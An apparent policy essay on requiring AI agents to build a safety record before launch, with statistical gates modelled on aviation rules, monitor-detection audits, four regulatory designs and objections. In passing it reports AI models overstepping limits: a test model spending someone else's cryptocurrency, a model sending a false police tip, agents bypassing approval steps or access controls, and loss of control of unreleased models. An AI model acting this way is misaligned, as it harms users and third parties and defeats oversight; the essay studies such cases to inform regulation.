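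An older bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of advanced models to join a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that deploying a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Even this strict bill would base release on test results rather than a record of use.

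### What companies promise

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies it first studied in 2024 all relied on *capability thresholds*. Under these policies, a company tests whether its model is close to being able to help make a biological weapon, for example, or carry out AI research by itself, and promises stronger safeguards if it is.

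A threshold of this kind depends on the worst thing a model could do. This is sensible for disasters that haven't happened, since nobody can wait for a record of those. But ordinary failures in an existing product don't trigger it, however many there are. A company could know that its chatbot handles suicidal users badly, launch an agent anyway, and still meet all its commitments on biological weapons.

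In July 2026, a panel of seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. The panel worked for the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for tougher action on AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. The panel's grades involve judgement, but anyone can check whether the commitments changed by comparing the old policies with their replacements.

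Anthropic's February revision shows how competition can weaken a pledge. The new policy commits the company to delaying dangerous models as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. There is a case for this, because if a less careful rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, one company's delay may protect nobody. But the commitment lapses when rivals are close, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest, so a safety requirement that a company sets for itself is unlikely to hold under close competition.

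### A worked example for agents

A regulator could model a numerical gate for agents on ETOPS, the rules for twin-engine jets. For illustration, it might use the engine-shutdown limit for 180-minute flights and allow at most 0.02 unauthorised actions per 1,000 agent-hours. An unauthorised action might be a payment the user didn't approve, a message sent to the wrong person, or an attempt to get around a website's access controls.

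By the rule of three, a company that observes no such actions needs 150,000 agent-hours (3 ÷ 0.00002) to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. A pilot with 1,000 users whose agents each run three hours a day would reach that total in 50 days. Ten million agents would reach it in less than a minute. In a full hour, they would produce about 200 unauthorised actions if their rate were at the limit, enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely.

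Requiring zero unauthorised actions would be a poor use of so much data, because most good agents would fail. An agent with half the permitted rate would have a 78% chance of at least one unauthorised action in 150,000 hours. With 1.5 million hours, the regulator could allow up to 20. An agent exactly at the permitted rate would then pass less than 5% of the time, and one with half that rate would pass about 92% of the time.

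So volume is not the obstacle that it was for self-driving cars and deaths. The difficulties are in what the company counts.

A record with no detected unauthorised actions is weaker evidence of safety if the company's monitors miss some. A regulator could estimate how many they miss by planting staged unauthorised actions in the logs. If the monitors catch 120 out of 200, they detect about 60%, and the company needs 250,000 hours with nothing detected instead of 150,000. Staged actions are probably easier to spot than real ones, though, so this estimate of the detection rate may be too high.

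Problems also take time to detect. OpenAI needed at least 67 days to discover that a model under test had spent someone else's cryptocurrency. If problems can stay hidden that long, the most recent 67 days shouldn't count toward a safety record yet, however many hours of use they include.

Requiring a safety record would depend on honest reporting, but a company would be counting the events that could block its own launch, and it could often decide that an ambiguous one didn't qualify. In a September letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published, a coalition of advocacy groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models. The July FRONTIER bill would have partly addressed this by requiring the largest developers to give licensed outside assessors access to unredacted records at any time, with penalties of up to $1 million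 per violation per day.

The unit of exposure can also be manipulated. An agent that spends 55 minutes of every hour waiting for email logs a full hour for five minutes of work. Unlike an engine, which can fail at any point in a flight, an idle agent has little chance to send a mistaken message. A count of actions that change something outside the agent, such as messages, payments and deletions, would be harder to inflate.

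A safety record covers one version of a model with one set of tools. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. If each version needs its own record, and hours count only after 67 days, a company that changes its model every month would never complete one. A regulator could accept hours from an older version when side-by-side tests show the new one is no worse, as Bishop and colleagues would for vehicles. GPT-6.1 Astra failed that kind of comparison, so at least some comparisons can catch a worse version.

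Even an honest and complete count wouldn't cover a prompt injection that nobody had tried yet. The limit would also permit a lot of harm at full scale, because ten million agents running three hours a day could take about 219,000 unauthorised actions a year without breaching it. That might be tolerable for misdirected calendar invitations but not for bank transfers, so the regulator would need a stricter limit for more serious actions.

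### Four designs

A requirement for a safety record could take several forms, which protect different people. The table shows what three of them, and no requirement at all, would mean for the launch of Dots.

| Design | What OpenAI would have had to do | Who gains most protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate for each domain | Show evidence about agents before launch | The agents' users and outsiders | Somebody must define the domain |
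| Gate on the whole firm | Bring ChatGPT up to a safety standard before launch | ChatGPT's existing users | The evidence may be irrelevant to agents |
| Cap that rises with the record | Start with few users or narrow permissions | The agents' users and outsiders | Attackers may wait until the product is popular |
| Free entry, liability and fast withdrawal | Launch at once and pay for any harm | People who can prove a loss that money can repair | It acts after the harm |

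A gate for each domain tests for the hazards of that domain. Waymo would have had to show how its cars handled closed freeway lanes, not how they drove in cities. The drawback is that a regulator has to judge every application. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with a proposed federal gate for new models, which would constrain developers only as far as the government's evaluators could keep pace with releases. The paper counts roughly five leading laboratories. OpenAI alone released more than 20 products and features on the day it announced Dots, and if five companies each did that every three months, the regulator would face more than 400 applications a year.

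The firm-wide gate is the only one of the four designs meant to directly protect an older product's users. OpenAI launched its browser agent Atlas before finishing its 120-day programme to help ChatGPT users in distress. A firm-wide gate could have made the company finish the programme first, and would have given managers a reason to put their best people on it. The same gate would have let Waymo expand immediately, because the company's injury record on city streets was excellent.

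The rule would also let a problem with one product hold up the entire company. An engineer who found a new hazard in the chatbot would delay every colleague's launch, so a manager might prefer that nobody looked. Some companies would put the new product in a separate subsidiary, as some trucking firms re-register to escape a bad history. A narrower rule would avoid some of this by requiring companies to fix only known, serious hazards before launch and giving them credit for hazards they found themselves.

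Under a rising cap on users, permissions or both, a company can enter immediately but only on a small scale. After 150,000 hours without an unauthorised action, the upper bound from the rule of three is 30 such actions in the next 1.5 million hours. If the user's bank blocks any payment above $50, those actions could cost at most $1,500. With a limit of $10,000, they could cost up to $300,000. The regulator can therefore relax either the cap on users or the spending limit, and wait for more evidence before relaxing the other.

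Limiting an agent's permissions can also produce evidence without much harm. While an agent has to ask before acting, each request the user refuses records a mistake the agent would have made alone. These refusals are precursor events, but an imperfect measure, because people often approve requests without reading them, and no refusal is recorded when an agent bypasses the approval step.

The case for free entry depends on how quickly a company or regulator can withdraw a bad product and whether money can repair the damage. After learning that people were using Grok to digitally undress strangers, X and xAI took 11 days to block such requests even on Grok's public account. Liability would at least have given them a reason to act sooner. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block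 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that liability is the hardest part to define, since a general principle has no force until somebody turns it into a workable standard.

Liability requires victims to know whom to sue, so it works better for a wrong payment, which appears on a bank statement, than for a leaked address.

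A rule can combine these designs. A cap on the new product doesn't protect users of the existing chatbot if both run on the same retrained model, so the rule would also need a check that the chatbot hasn't become worse. That check takes less work than a firm-wide gate because the company already has the old version to compare with.

### Objections and replies

General-purpose models make domains hard to define. The same chatbot writes poems, explains tax law and comforts the bereaved, and no regulator could require a permit for each. But companies control which actions a model can take. Sending messages, spending money, posting in public, editing photos of other people and moving a machine are separate permissions that someone has to turn on. A rule could list these permissions, as California's rule for driverless cars lists seven changes that require an amended permit. The list would miss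 some expansions, such as when users gradually start treating a chatbot as a therapist. The rule would also have to cover firms that connect another company's model to new tools, because a model's safety can depend heavily on the software around it.

Large companies would find any safety-record requirement easier to meet. A start-up with 200 users whose agents run three hours a day would need 250 days to log 150,000 hours. Outside audits also cost money, and the industry group NetChoice objects that they could expose trade secrets, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A regulator can reduce the burden by requiring less evidence from small products. The July FRONTIER bill reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Under a rising cap on users,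 a firm with 200 users might need no record at all until it wanted many more. Size is only a rough guide to danger, though, because a small firm that lets agents move large sums could do more damage than a big one that lets them book restaurants.

A firm-wide gate has the opposite bias. It favours new companies, because they have no older products to hold them back. That could help competition, but nobody has observed how safe those companies are.

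Waiting can also hurt people. It can delay driverless taxis that would replace more dangerous drivers. It can also delay an agent that helps disabled people use websites, a benefit that a count of incidents leaves out. Whether requiring a safety record justifies the delay depends partly on how quickly the company would otherwise withdraw a faulty product. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of being sound and bringing 10 units of benefit a month, and a 10% chance of being faulty and causing 200 units of harm a month. A two-month delay that is sure to reveal the fault would lose 18 units of benefit on average. It would prevent an average of 40 units of harm if a faulty product would otherwise stay on sale for two months, but only about 10 if the company would withdraw it within two weeks or so, which is too little to justify the delay. The case for requiring a safety record is therefore weaker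 when companies detect faults quickly after release, and stronger when detection is slow, as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs was in 2026.

Companies also argue that competitors, especially in China, will not wait. This argument is weaker for sales inside a country, because the country can apply the same rule to everyone who sells there. The July FRONTIER bill covered any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, wherever it was based. The competition around Dots was also largely domestic, since OpenAI and Meta are both American. Companies in one country could also agree to slow down together. A July 2026 bill would let them coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice first, according to Office of Sen. Schiff (2026).

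Rivals can still gain experience in their home markets, and some models can still be downloaded by anyone. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions on developers become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite a company that offered the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the estimated original cost. People can also cheaply remove the safeguards from downloaded models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend also preparing the rest of society, such as by letting fewer employees see sensitive files and requiring a colleague's approval for access. These measures work against any agent, including one that no regulator has approved. They complement a safety-record requirement, which can still delay the products that most people use.

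The last objection is that a safety record in one domain may say little about safety in a new one. The evidence from Waymo's freeway driving and from chatbots turned into agents largely supports this. A million safe conversations contain no payments, so they can't show how often an agent will pay the wrong person. Any count of unauthorised actions has to come from operating in the new domain under close limits.

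An older product can still provide evidence about the company. Its staff have already had to find, report and fix problems, and they will probably handle the next product in a similar way. Anthropic took two months to detect and report that its model had sent a false tip to the police, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the company had tried to fix the fault. Delays and repeated failures like these seem more likely than an accident rate to carry over to a new product, because they depend more on the organisation than on the task. Researchers have not yet tested this in AI companies, so a regulator would have better grounds for using a firm's past conduct to decide how closely to monitor it than to decide whether to allow it into a new domain.
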